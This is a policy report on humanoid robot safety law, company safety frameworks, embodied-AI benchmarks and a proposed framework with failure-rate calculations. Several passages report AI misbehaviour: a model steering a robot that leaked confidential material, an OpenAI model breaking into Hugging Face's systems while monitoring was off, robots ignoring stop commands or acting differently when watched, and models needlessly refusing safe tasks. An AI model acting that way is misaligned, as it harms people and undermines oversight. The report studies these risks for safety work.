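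The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under laws such as the machinery rules. The Act originally applied these requirements to products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 August 2028 in spring 2026. The machinery rules apply before either date. Parliament and the member states also negotiated over whether machinery should meet the AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, so makers would need to check the amended text for both the start date and the law that applies.

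Two other EU laws cover problems that humanoids have already had. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products have had to report actively exploited security flaws within 24 hours since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027 they must also provide security updates and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. Unitree's customers lacked this information in August 2026. New product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, count software as a product. Someone injured by a robot after a bad update could therefore claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless.

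### US workplace and consumer law

The United States has no federal safety standard written for humanoids. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) says on its *Robotics* page that there are "currently no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry". The page still refers to a 2012 American standard that adopts the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

General workplace rules still apply. Employers have to guard dangerous machinery, and the General Duty Clause requires them to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A chapter of OSHA's technical manual helps its inspectors assess fixed, collaborative and mobile industrial robots. The chapter is not a rule, but OSHA may base a citation on it, according to the law firm Orr & Reno in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

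One of these rules fits humanoids badly. Before workers service a machine, the employer normally has to cut off its energy and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it on by accident. A humanoid that loses power while standing may fall and knock over the technician, so it has to sit, lie down or hang from a frame first. An employer can arrange this fairly easily, but only if the maker explains how to put the robot in a stable position.

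OSHA's rules apply to employers, so they protect warehouse workers beside Digit and the staff who test prototypes at Figure and Tesla. They do not require a maker to get approval before selling a humanoid. OSHA recognises private laboratories that test certain workplace products, and one approved Digit on a customer's production line. It has also recognised the testing company UL for a standard on service, education and entertainment robots, according to *OSHA expands UL LLC's NRTL recognition to include new robotics safety standard*.

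On 23 November 2026, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked the public which humanoid robot hazards deserve most attention and which tests would measure the robots' safety in realistic conditions. The institute is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 and proposed no rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). Any resulting rule would probably take years.

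The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots mostly after they go on sale. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, it must report the defect within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Most consumer goods, other than children's products, don't need independent testing before they are sold. 1X can therefore sell NEO in the United States without first showing a federal agency how the robot behaves around young children.

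The strictest federal barrier to selling humanoids concerns national security. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk. New models can no longer get the authorisation they usually need for import or sale, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Robot Report article. This affects Unitree far more than any American injury rule, but it would not stop an American company from selling a robot that could injure people by falling on them.

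### Whether state frontier AI laws reach robot companies

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. These laws don't cover most humanoid companies, because coverage depends on how much computing was used to train a model and on the developer's revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model must publish a framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and from 2028 it will also require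 annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

Robot models use far less computing than this. NVIDIA reported in its 2025 paper on GR00T N1 that the main training took about 50,000 hours on its H100 chips. One such chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was at most

50,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ operations

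That is less than 1/500 of California's threshold. OpenVLA's developers reported 21,500 hours on older chips for their 2024 open research model, which is less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. Both models started from existing language and vision models, but those were small too. Newer robot models are probably larger, but a successor to GR00T N1 would need several hundred times as much computing to reach the threshold.

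| Company | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Model above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Almost certainly, among its general Gemini models |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Not GR00T N1 |
| Tesla | Yes | No estimate found for Optimus |
| Boston Dynamics | Yes, through Hyundai | No estimate found |
| Agility Robotics | No, about $1.8 million in 2025 | No estimate found |
| Figure, 1X and Unitree | Probably not | No estimate found |

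A company has to meet both tests, so Hyundai's car sales alone don't bring Boston Dynamics under the law. Google is the clearest example of a robotics developer that the laws cover, but they cover it because of its general-purpose models.

Even for Google, the framework California requires deals with catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A humanoid breaking one person's arm would fall far below that level. The duty to report incidents is somewhat broader, because it includes loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore have to report a single injury if it lost control of a model above the threshold that was directing a humanoid, and someone was hurt as a result. It would not have to report an injury from an ordinary fall.

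These laws could apply to more robot makers if those companies begin to build on larger models. When California measures the computing used to train a model, it counts both the original training and any later changes. A start-up that adapted a very large open model for its humanoid might therefore become a frontier developer, even if it had paid for only a tiny part of the training, though the law's text is unclear on this. If the start-up did count, its low revenue would exempt it from publishing a framework, but it would have to publish a shorter report on the model before releasing it.

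## How the companies compare, and whether the comparison is fair

State frontier AI laws apply to few humanoid makers, so these companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The table compares their answers to the eight questions with those in Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | 1. Severe risks | 2. Thresholds | 3. Tests and timing | 4. Safeguards tied to results | 5. Stopping or withholding | 6. Theft and takeover | 7. Responsibility and review | 8. Results and revisions |
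|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's frontier framework (reference) | Published | Published | Published | Published | Partial | Published | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's robotics documents | Partial | Not found | Partial | Not found | Not found | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Figure AI | Partial | Not found | Partial | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Agility Robotics | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not found | Partial | Partial | Partial |
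| Boston Dynamics | Partial | Partial | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partial | Partial | Not found |
| NVIDIA (Halos only) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not found | Partial | Partial | Not found |
| 1X | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not found | Not found | Partial | Not found | Not found |
| Tesla | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
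| Unitree | Partial | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partial | Partial | Not found | Partial |

Google's framework also has gaps. Google withholds a model until an internal body accepts the risk, but it doesn't define an acceptable risk or name the person who decides. It keeps a log of changes to the framework, but says only that it "aims" to share results with the authorities.

The searches behind the table date from early December 2026, and some were more thorough than others. Tesla's row is based on press coverage of its September production and October earnings call, while DeepMind's is based on model cards, release posts and product pages. The searches did not cover Figure's website, Unitree's manuals and terms of use, Agility's securities filings, or 1X's terms of sale. Tesla's eight blanks are therefore weaker evidence of real gaps than DeepMind's three.

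None of the eight robot developers fully answers any question. Seven name some of the risks, which is the easiest part because it doesn't commit a company to anything. Six publish something about theft or takeover, which buyers already know about from ordinary software.

Nearly all the companies fail the fifth question, on when they would stop or withhold a product. Only Unitree has a partial answer, and it comes from a pledge about weapons rather than a safety test. On the fourth question, Agility and NVIDIA do tie safeguards to results, but the safeguards respond to people near the robot or a blocked camera, not to a poor result from an AI model.

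The companies that partly answer the question about thresholds do so only for hardware or distances, such as the failure rate of Digit's safety computer or the two-metre boundary around Atlas. DeepMind tests a model's judgement in detail but sets no pass mark. None of the eight companies publishes a figure that connects a model's judgement to the robot's physical safety, such as how often the model may send the robot a dangerous instruction.

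### Where a supplier's framework stops

Google's framework covers what a general-purpose model can do in digital form, and machine standards cover how a robot's body moves and stops. Neither covers a robot that works properly but carries out a bad instruction. The essay *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that current work keeps robots from bumping into people but leaves the model's decisions "entirely unguarded".

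For humanoids, the essay also overstates progress on the bumping problem by treating it as solved. Siemens researchers could not assign a performance level to a walking robot's stop function because the stop depended on balancing software whose failure rate was unknown.

A model that refuses a request in text may not refuse it when controlling a robot. *The case for physical AI safety*, which announces a new institute for research on the subject, cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude steered a robot. Claude photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. One experiment is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to accept a supplier's chatbot tests as evidence of a robot's safety.

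Part of the difficulty is technical. To make a VLA, developers often take a model that reads text and images and reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to movements. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot remotely. The finished model outputs movements instead of words, so a filter designed to detect dangerous sentences can't check its output.

Google could extend its framework to robots by adding a domain for physical harm, without changing its basic method. Google says in the framework that it is still looking for other risk domains, and that it may check models below the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

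### Local injuries and shared updates

The simplest argument against asking robot companies for safety frameworks is that frontier AI frameworks deal with mass harm, while a robot accident usually hurts one person. *Open questions in physical AI safety* agrees that a typical failure is one injury or one crash. *The case for physical AI safety* adds that market pressure discourages ordinary failures. Robot models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts on controlled benchmarks, and few families would keep a robot that failed one task in five. But market pressure works best on frequent failures, because a buyer who watches a robot fold towels for a week learns almost nothing about a fault that injures someone once in a thousand years of use.

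In the best-known reply, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an attacker equipped with advanced AI. *Open questions in physical AI safety* makes a similar point that doesn't depend on an attacker. Robots that share a model also share its mistakes, and the essay concludes that collective risk grows faster than the number of robots.

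The average number of injuries grows in proportion to the number of robots, whether or not they share a flaw, but a shared flaw makes the worst day far worse. If each of 10,000 robots has a one-in-a-million chance per day of seriously injuring someone, there will be one injury every 100 days on average. If the robots fail independently, two injuries will fall on the same day about once in 55 years. If every failure comes from one flaw that strikes all the robots together, 10,000 injuries will happen on a single day about once in 2,700 years, with none in between. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which independent robot failures would practically never cause but a shared failure could.

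Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, probably closer to the first. Robots running the same model work in different rooms, so if the model mistakes a crouching child for a cushion, the injuries will occur in different homes over weeks or months. Many robots would fail on the same day only if they shared a trigger, such as a faulty update, a cloud outage or an attack.

The maker can also use the update channel to withdraw a bad model from every robot overnight, much faster than garages can repair recalled cars. To use that advantage, the company has to count incidents and decide beforehand how many would justify a withdrawal. In the table, seven of the eight developers have "Not found" for question 5, on stopping a product, and five have it for question 8, on publishing results.

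The RAND scenario is still remote for humanoids. In its worst case, hijacked robots, trucks and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless locomotives block the railway. Its count of robots covers drones, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots of all kinds, and there are far fewer humanoids. Counterpoint Research projects humanoid shipments of more than 50,000 for 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), and *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000.

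Vermeer and colleagues also concede that existing security practices, "if properly applied", could reduce the danger. But Unitree's G1 robots all shared one encryption key, so a buyer can't assume that makers apply those practices properly.

### Whether machine law already covers humanoids

European industry has argued hardest that existing rules are enough. Hartmut Rauen, deputy executive director of the German machine builders' association VDMA, warned of "burdensome double regulation" for AI in machinery, according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the EU's AI rules where possible, as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports. Both were talking about the AI Act, but their reasoning also applies to voluntary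 frameworks for humanoids, since a second set of documents adds cost when a machine must already pass a safety assessment. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the duplication costs a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That estimate covers legal compliance, which costs much more than publishing a policy.

Industry largely got what it wanted from an EU regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that moves the main AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). But the European Commission has until August 2028 to add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) accept that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime,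 but object that standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation's own record-keeping duty should help from January 2027 if the brake counts as a "self-evolving" system. VDMA itself had warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might create more confusion than it removed, and the two-year wait for the requirements is fairly close to such a solution.

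General-purpose robots are also hard to certify because an assessor needs to know what the machine is for. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car mostly stays on roads, while future robots may enter homes, shops and schools. They consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to judge an AI model's behaviour. *Open questions in physical AI safety* adds that engineers have no accepted method for certifying a learned controller under the main standards for industrial robots and functional safety.

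The best answer to both objections is to certify a separate safety layer rather than the model. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is safe in the worst case. His company combines independent safety controls with a skin that senses touch and nearby objects.

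This approach works well against collisions, whatever task the robot is doing. It works less well in care, where a robot that lifts a patient has to enter the forbidden zone. It also doesn't account for a movement's purpose, so a force limit that prevents a harmful movement also prevents a helpful one that needs the same force. *Open questions in physical AI safety* gives the example of pressing on someone's chest hard enough to break ribs, which may be right during resuscitation and is an assault otherwise.

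Liability law covers some of what certification misses, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But according to the Oxford Martin School researcher, nobody has yet tested product liability and consumer law on robots like these. Courts also need a standard of care to judge a company against, and insurers need a history of claims to set a price, but neither exists for a home humanoid whose model keeps changing.

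Perlo and colleagues describe how Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. A home humanoid has no such designated company, even though its maker, model supplier and remote operator may be three different firms.

If a company published a safety framework, a court could ask whether the company had kept to its own limits. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing one. A company that publishes takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing, which is probably the strongest argument for making frameworks compulsory.

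### How capable robot models are

A VLA that folds laundry can't design a virus or break into a bank, so most of the thresholds in frontier frameworks are irrelevant to it. The robots are also unreliable. Rachman and colleagues call today's versatile AI robots "glitchy", and they quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. *The case for physical AI safety* concedes that an AI system could currently get something done in the physical world more easily by persuading a person than by controlling a robot.

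The opposing argument concerns the model that gives the VLA its instructions. DeepMind built its robot planner, ER 2, on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a general-purpose model already directs robots. *The case for physical AI safety* warns that such a system, once jailbroken or hacked, could collect the parts of a weapon, assemble it and put it in a crowded place. Today an attacker who lacks the skill needs human helpers, any of whom might refuse or call the police. The institute behind the essay has an interest in presenting the field as neglected, and current robots are nowhere near capable of such an attack. But model developers set thresholds before a model reaches them, and humanoid companies are trying to build hands that can assemble small parts.

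A more immediate difference, raised by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, is that a physical body may make an AI system much harder to roll back, isolate or shut off. For example, a developer can restore a deleted file from a copy but can't undo a scald to someone's hand. This is a reason to test robot models before each update, even if their abilities are modest.

None of the eight questions requires a policy on biological weapons, and it would be unfair to mark Figure down for lacking one. It is fair to ask any company that updates an AI model in robots near people what it tests before the update and what result would stop it. How much the company should publish depends on where its robots work. A maker that keeps its robots behind barriers can reasonably publish less about its model than 1X, whose robot will work in homes with children.

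### What AI developers could learn from machine safety

The eight questions come from frontier AI safety frameworks, so they favour companies that write such frameworks. A machine inspector would ask for a maximum failure rate, an outside assessor and a guard that doesn't depend on someone switching it on. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would do much worse by those criteria.

Google may conclude from its tests that attackers are unlikely to get past a model's safeguards, but it sets no figure for "unlikely". The figure matters because, as Rachman and colleagues show, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Likewise, a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons lets through 100 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. Automated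 testing makes that many attempts feasible. xAI has already published a numerical limit for its own models, although that limit, one dangerous answer in 20, is loose.

Failure rates don't transfer perfectly to deliberate misuse, however. A worn relay fails at random, while an attacker who finds a wording that defeats a filter can reuse it and share it with others, so the rate measured last month may be useless. Developers could instead report how many hours skilled testers needed to defeat the safeguards, and repeat the measurement after each update.

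Independent certification would be harder for AI developers to copy. A certifier such as TÜV can refuse a certificate because it applies a standard with pass marks. No comparable standard exists for dangerous AI abilities, so an outsider can mainly check whether a company followed its own rules, as Anthropic's yearly reviewer does. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety evaluations and certification before the public can use AI-driven robots, but certifiers would first need such a standard.

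Accident investigation could start sooner. Vermeer and colleagues cite aviation, including the US National Transportation Safety Board, as an imperfect precedent for overseeing robots. The board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI's own chief scientist explained why the company's monitoring was off.

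Machine builders also have a simple remedy for that failure, the interlock, which keeps a factory press from starting while its guard is open, however safe the operator thinks the job is. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. An interlock would prevent the computers from starting such a run until the monitoring was on. To catch another model whose abilities the company has underestimated, the interlock would have to cover every large run, including those OpenAI considers harmless.

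## What a safety framework for humanoid robots would need to contain

A framework for humanoids could borrow its structure from AI developers' frameworks and its failure rates from machine safety. Researchers have already proposed many of the parts, though mostly for robots in general and with few numbers. Parts taken from published proposals are cited below. The thresholds, numerical limits and division of duties are new suggestions, and others may well improve on them.

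### Harms the framework should name

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, divide the dangers into hazards that depend on context, behaviour that conflicts with people's values, and deliberate misuse or attack. Perlo and colleagues also count economic and social harms, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on robots. Those matter, but a robot maker can hardly test for them before a release. A company's framework could start with six harms that it can test for or limit:

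- Injury by contact or fall, including injury from whatever the robot is holding.
- Unsafe plans, in which every part works as designed but the action is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.
- Deliberate misuse by someone with permission to use the robot, from a teenager testing what it will agree to do to an owner who wants to hurt somebody.
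- Remote takeover of one robot or a whole fleet.
- Surveillance by an intruder, the owner or the company itself. Sinha and colleagues cite a robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.
- Loss of human control, in which the robot keeps acting after an authorised person has tried to stop or correct it.

Loss of control is the most speculative of these in its extreme form. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots might accumulate resources or behave differently when people are watching, but the evidence they cite for such deception comes from language models. A robot that takes ten seconds to obey a stop command has a control problem whatever the cause, so a company can begin by measuring failures of this kind. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose timing how long a robot takes to accept a human override and counting how often it uses an ability that it has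 but is not authorised to use.

The company also has to define "severe". Frontier AI frameworks reserve the word for large-scale harm, which would exclude nearly every robot accident. A better definition for humanoids would include any death or permanent injury, any lesser injury that the same fault causes at several locations, and any intrusion that gives an attacker control of more than one robot.

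No list of specific dangers will be complete. Traditional hazard analysis examines a machine's functions one at a time, which works for a press with five functions. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't scale to robots that take open-ended instructions. A robot that can perform 20 actions on 200 kinds of object in 50 places has 200,000 combinations to check, without counting differences in who is in the room. The paper presents an automated method that generates dangerous scenarios and turns general standards into specific requirements for them. This should find cases that engineers would miss, but a safety framework also needs limits that still work in cases nobody thought of, such as a maximum speed near people.

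### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 suggest that AI models recognise household dangers much better than they avoid them. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, so the only safe response is to decline. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. Chang and colleagues first asked 12 general-purpose models whether following each instruction would be risky. They then had the same models control a simulated robot arm using camera images, and checked the state of the simulation for harm.

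Ten of the 12 models called more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two safely refused in more than 70% of the trials when they controlled the arm. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Safely refused when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
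| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

In the remaining trials the model failed at the task without causing harm. Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate only because it failed 93.8% of the time.

In about half of the harmful trials, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models did worst on poisoning. When told to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, they refused in 6.7% of trials and caused harm in 61.1%. Putting down a bottle looks harmless because any injury would come later. When Chang and colleagues reminded the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% of trials.

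These rates can't predict how often a humanoid would injure someone, because Chang and colleagues used a single arm at a table and their simulator registers dangerous positions, not burns or broken bones. They also ran the models at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning might improve the results, although asking the models to write a short rationale before each action made almost no difference. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company should not offer good results on question-and-answer tests, such as the early ASIMOV benchmarks, as evidence of what its model will do when it controls an arm.

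Refusing is also the easier part of the job, because most household tasks are acceptable if the robot takes care. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models' written decisions on 1,092 single images and 540 image sequences. The model had to choose whether to carry on, refuse, ask a question, continue with precautions, recover from a mistake or hand over to a person. An answer counted as correct only if the model also identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences right.

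Opus 5.5 never agreed to carry out a harmful request, but in 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out directly, it did something else, such as adding precautions or refusing. In 27.1% of the sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to continue with care and named the risk, its proposed next step or precautions were inadequate. Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on safety examples. Both improved overall, but the share of recoverable mistakes that the larger one handed to a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

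The third benchmark, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), describes each room in text, so models don't have to interpret images. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time. When it planned whole household tasks in rooms with about 12 hazards each, only 35.8% of its plans were both successful and safe. With safety examples, written guidelines and an instruction to check its own plan, it reached 78.2%, the best result of the nine models. Newer models would probably do better, but this score more than doubled when only the instructions changed. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and the test should be repeated when either changes.

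A framework should therefore require tests in which the model controls a real or simulated robot, with the same instructions it will have in customers' robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes classifying every trial as a safe success, safe failure, unsafe success or unsafe failure. Under an ordinary success rate, a trial counts as a success if the robot delivers the soup, even if it brushed past a toddler on the way. The company would set a maximum rate for each unsafe outcome, with a stricter limit for severe harm, and a separate limit for needless refusals.

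### Thresholds for ability and setting

Chang and colleagues also tested VLAs, which almost never declined an instruction but caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks, it became more competent and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A company that relies on its robot's clumsiness for safety will lose that safeguard as the robot improves, so it has good reason to set capability thresholds before that happens.

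A robot's setting matters as much as its abilities, since the same arm movement may be harmless in an empty warehouse and dangerous in a nursery. Perlo and colleagues similarly recommend certification requirements that depend on both. The table lists this report's five proposed thresholds.

| Threshold | A company reaches it when | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Working without barriers | People can walk to where the robot could reach them or fall on them | A measured stopping time and distance, and a failure rate for the whole stop function, including balance |
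| Entering homes | The robot works near people nobody has trained, including children | Contact limits suited to children, tests on hidden household hazards, and rules for cameras and visitors |
| Handling dangerous tools or substances | The robot succeeds in half of its test attempts with knives, hot liquids, medicines or strong chemicals | Separate tests for each group of objects, and a block on any group it has not passed |
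| Acting without a remote supervisor | Nobody is watching who could intervene within seconds | Limits on missed dangers and needless calls for help, and a safe response to a lost connection |
| Running a large fleet on one model | One update or account can affect more than 1,000 robots | Gradual updates, a tested way to restore the old version, and a cap on the robots one account can command |

For dangerous tools, the tests should begin well before the robot succeeds half the time. A company could start testing at a success rate of 20%, when the robot is still too clumsy to be trusted with a knife. Google similarly sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels.

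A robot that crosses two thresholds needs evidence that it is safe when both apply at once. It may be safe using a knife in a restaurant kitchen and safe in a home with its hands empty, but unsafe slicing bread at home beside a four-year-old who wants to help.

The permitted conditions also have to be specific enough to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out the tools, the loads, the distance to people and the network connection. It proposes that the robot's software check these conditions before each task, then allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer it to a person. For example, the software might let a robot carry a tray at full speed through an empty room, slow it down when someone comes in, and refuse the task if a required sensor has failed.

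Remote supervision is less effective when one person watches many robots. Suppose a supervisor watches 50 robots, each of which needs three minutes of help every two hours. The supervisor would receive 25 requests an hour, which would take 75 minutes to handle, so the queue would keep growing. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too readily can overwhelm their operators, and the small model that handed over 55.6% of recoverable mistakes would overwhelm them. A company that counts a remote supervisor as a safeguard should publish how many robots each supervisor watches and how long the robots wait for help.

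### How many hours prove a low failure rate

For physical failures, a framework could adopt the limit for performance level d, which is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing that directly takes a long time. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the company needs enough hours that a robot failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

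T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, T, the required operating time without such a failure, is about three million hours. A fleet of 500 robots running 16 hours a day would log 8,000 hours a day and reach that total in 375 days. One dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days. Agility has reported just over 65,000 hours for Digit in total, so a rule requiring this evidence before any sale would effectively ban sales.

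Even three million hours without a failure can leave rare situations poorly tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or luck. If children were near the robots for only 1% of the time, the record contains 30,000 hours with children, and the upper limit on the failure rate for those hours is one per 10,000 hours.

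The acceptable failure rate also depends on fleet size. At one dangerous failure per million hours, 100,000 home robots working four hours a day would have one every two and a half days on average. A maker that grows from hundreds of robots to hundreds of thousands should therefore have to meet a stricter limit.

Software updates cause the biggest difficulty. An update that changes how the robot moves or decides creates, in effect, a different machine, so hours logged before the update apply only to the old one. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 103 days after version 2. If the 500 robots received a new model that often, they would log 824,000 hours between updates. Even with no failures, those hours would rule out only rates above about one failure per 275,000 hours, and the count would restart with the next update.

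Some of the evidence collected before an update still applies afterward. Giving the robot a new voice doesn't change how it walks, and a small correction to its grip probably leaves most of the record valid. But nobody has an accepted way to calculate how much of the record remains valid, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists this as an open research problem: how to determine which evidence an update invalidates. Until someone solves it, a company should state in advance which kinds of change require it to start the record again from zero, because it will be tempted to call every update minor.

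### What separate controllers and simulation can add

A separate safety controller reduces the amount of evidence needed, because an accident then requires two things to go wrong. Suppose the AI model commands a dangerous movement less than once per 1,000 hours, and the controller fails to block fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, dangerous movements get through less than once per million hours:

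(1 / 1,000 hours) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 1,000,000 hours

By the same rule, the company can support the first figure with about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous command, and the second with about 3,000 deliberate triggers of the controller without a miss. Together, the two tests give at least 90% confidence instead of 95%. When the company updates the model but not the controller, it mainly has to repeat the 3,000 hours, which 20 test robots could do in under ten days.

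The calculation fails if the model and the controller make mistakes in the same situations, for instance because they share a camera. The controller should have its own sensors where possible, and its test triggers should include the conditions in which the model does worst. After an update, the company has to check that the new movements stay within the range it tested the controller on.

A controller that limits speed, force and distance will not stop a robot from gently placing a bottle of medicine beside a baby. For such plans, Sinha and colleagues describe guardrails that use AI to examine proposed actions before the robot carries them out. They also note that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot has to understand nearly everything. It may therefore miss the same hazards as the robot's model, so the maker should test the guardrail separately.

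Simulation can supply the test hours. Ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed accumulate three million hours in 12.5 days, and the company can repeat this after each update without endangering anyone. Simulated robots can also spend all day on rare events, such as encounters with a crawling child, which a real robot may face for only a few minutes a month.

But a simulated robot can fail only in ways the simulator represents. The simulator Chang and colleagues used doesn't model heat or breakage, so it could never show a robot scalding someone. Sinha and colleagues accept that the case for a robot's safety has to rest largely on tests away from customers, because real-world testing is itself dangerous. They recommend combining many imperfect simulations with a limited number of physical trials. For example, a company could run the same few hundred situations in both. If the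 simulation predicted only half of the real robot's falls, the company should at least double the fall rate it reports from simulation.

### The safety case and the order of release

All of this evidence belongs in a safety case. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of a panel at this year's SAE World Congress, reports that the panellists expected companies to build confidence from several layers of evidence instead of trying to prove perfect performance. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the safety case's main claim should cover the versions of the robot and the model, the tasks, the tools, the surroundings, who has authority over the robot, and how much risk is acceptable.

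For a home robot, the claim might be that model version 12, on one particular body, may tidy cold, unbreakable objects in homes without children under five. Its hands would move at no more than half a metre per second, and a remote supervisor would have to be able to respond within ten seconds. A reader can challenge each part of that claim. The company can also use it to identify when to reopen the case, for instance when it wants to let the robot carry hot drinks. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls this a "living deployment argument", which the company keeps revising as it learns from incidents.

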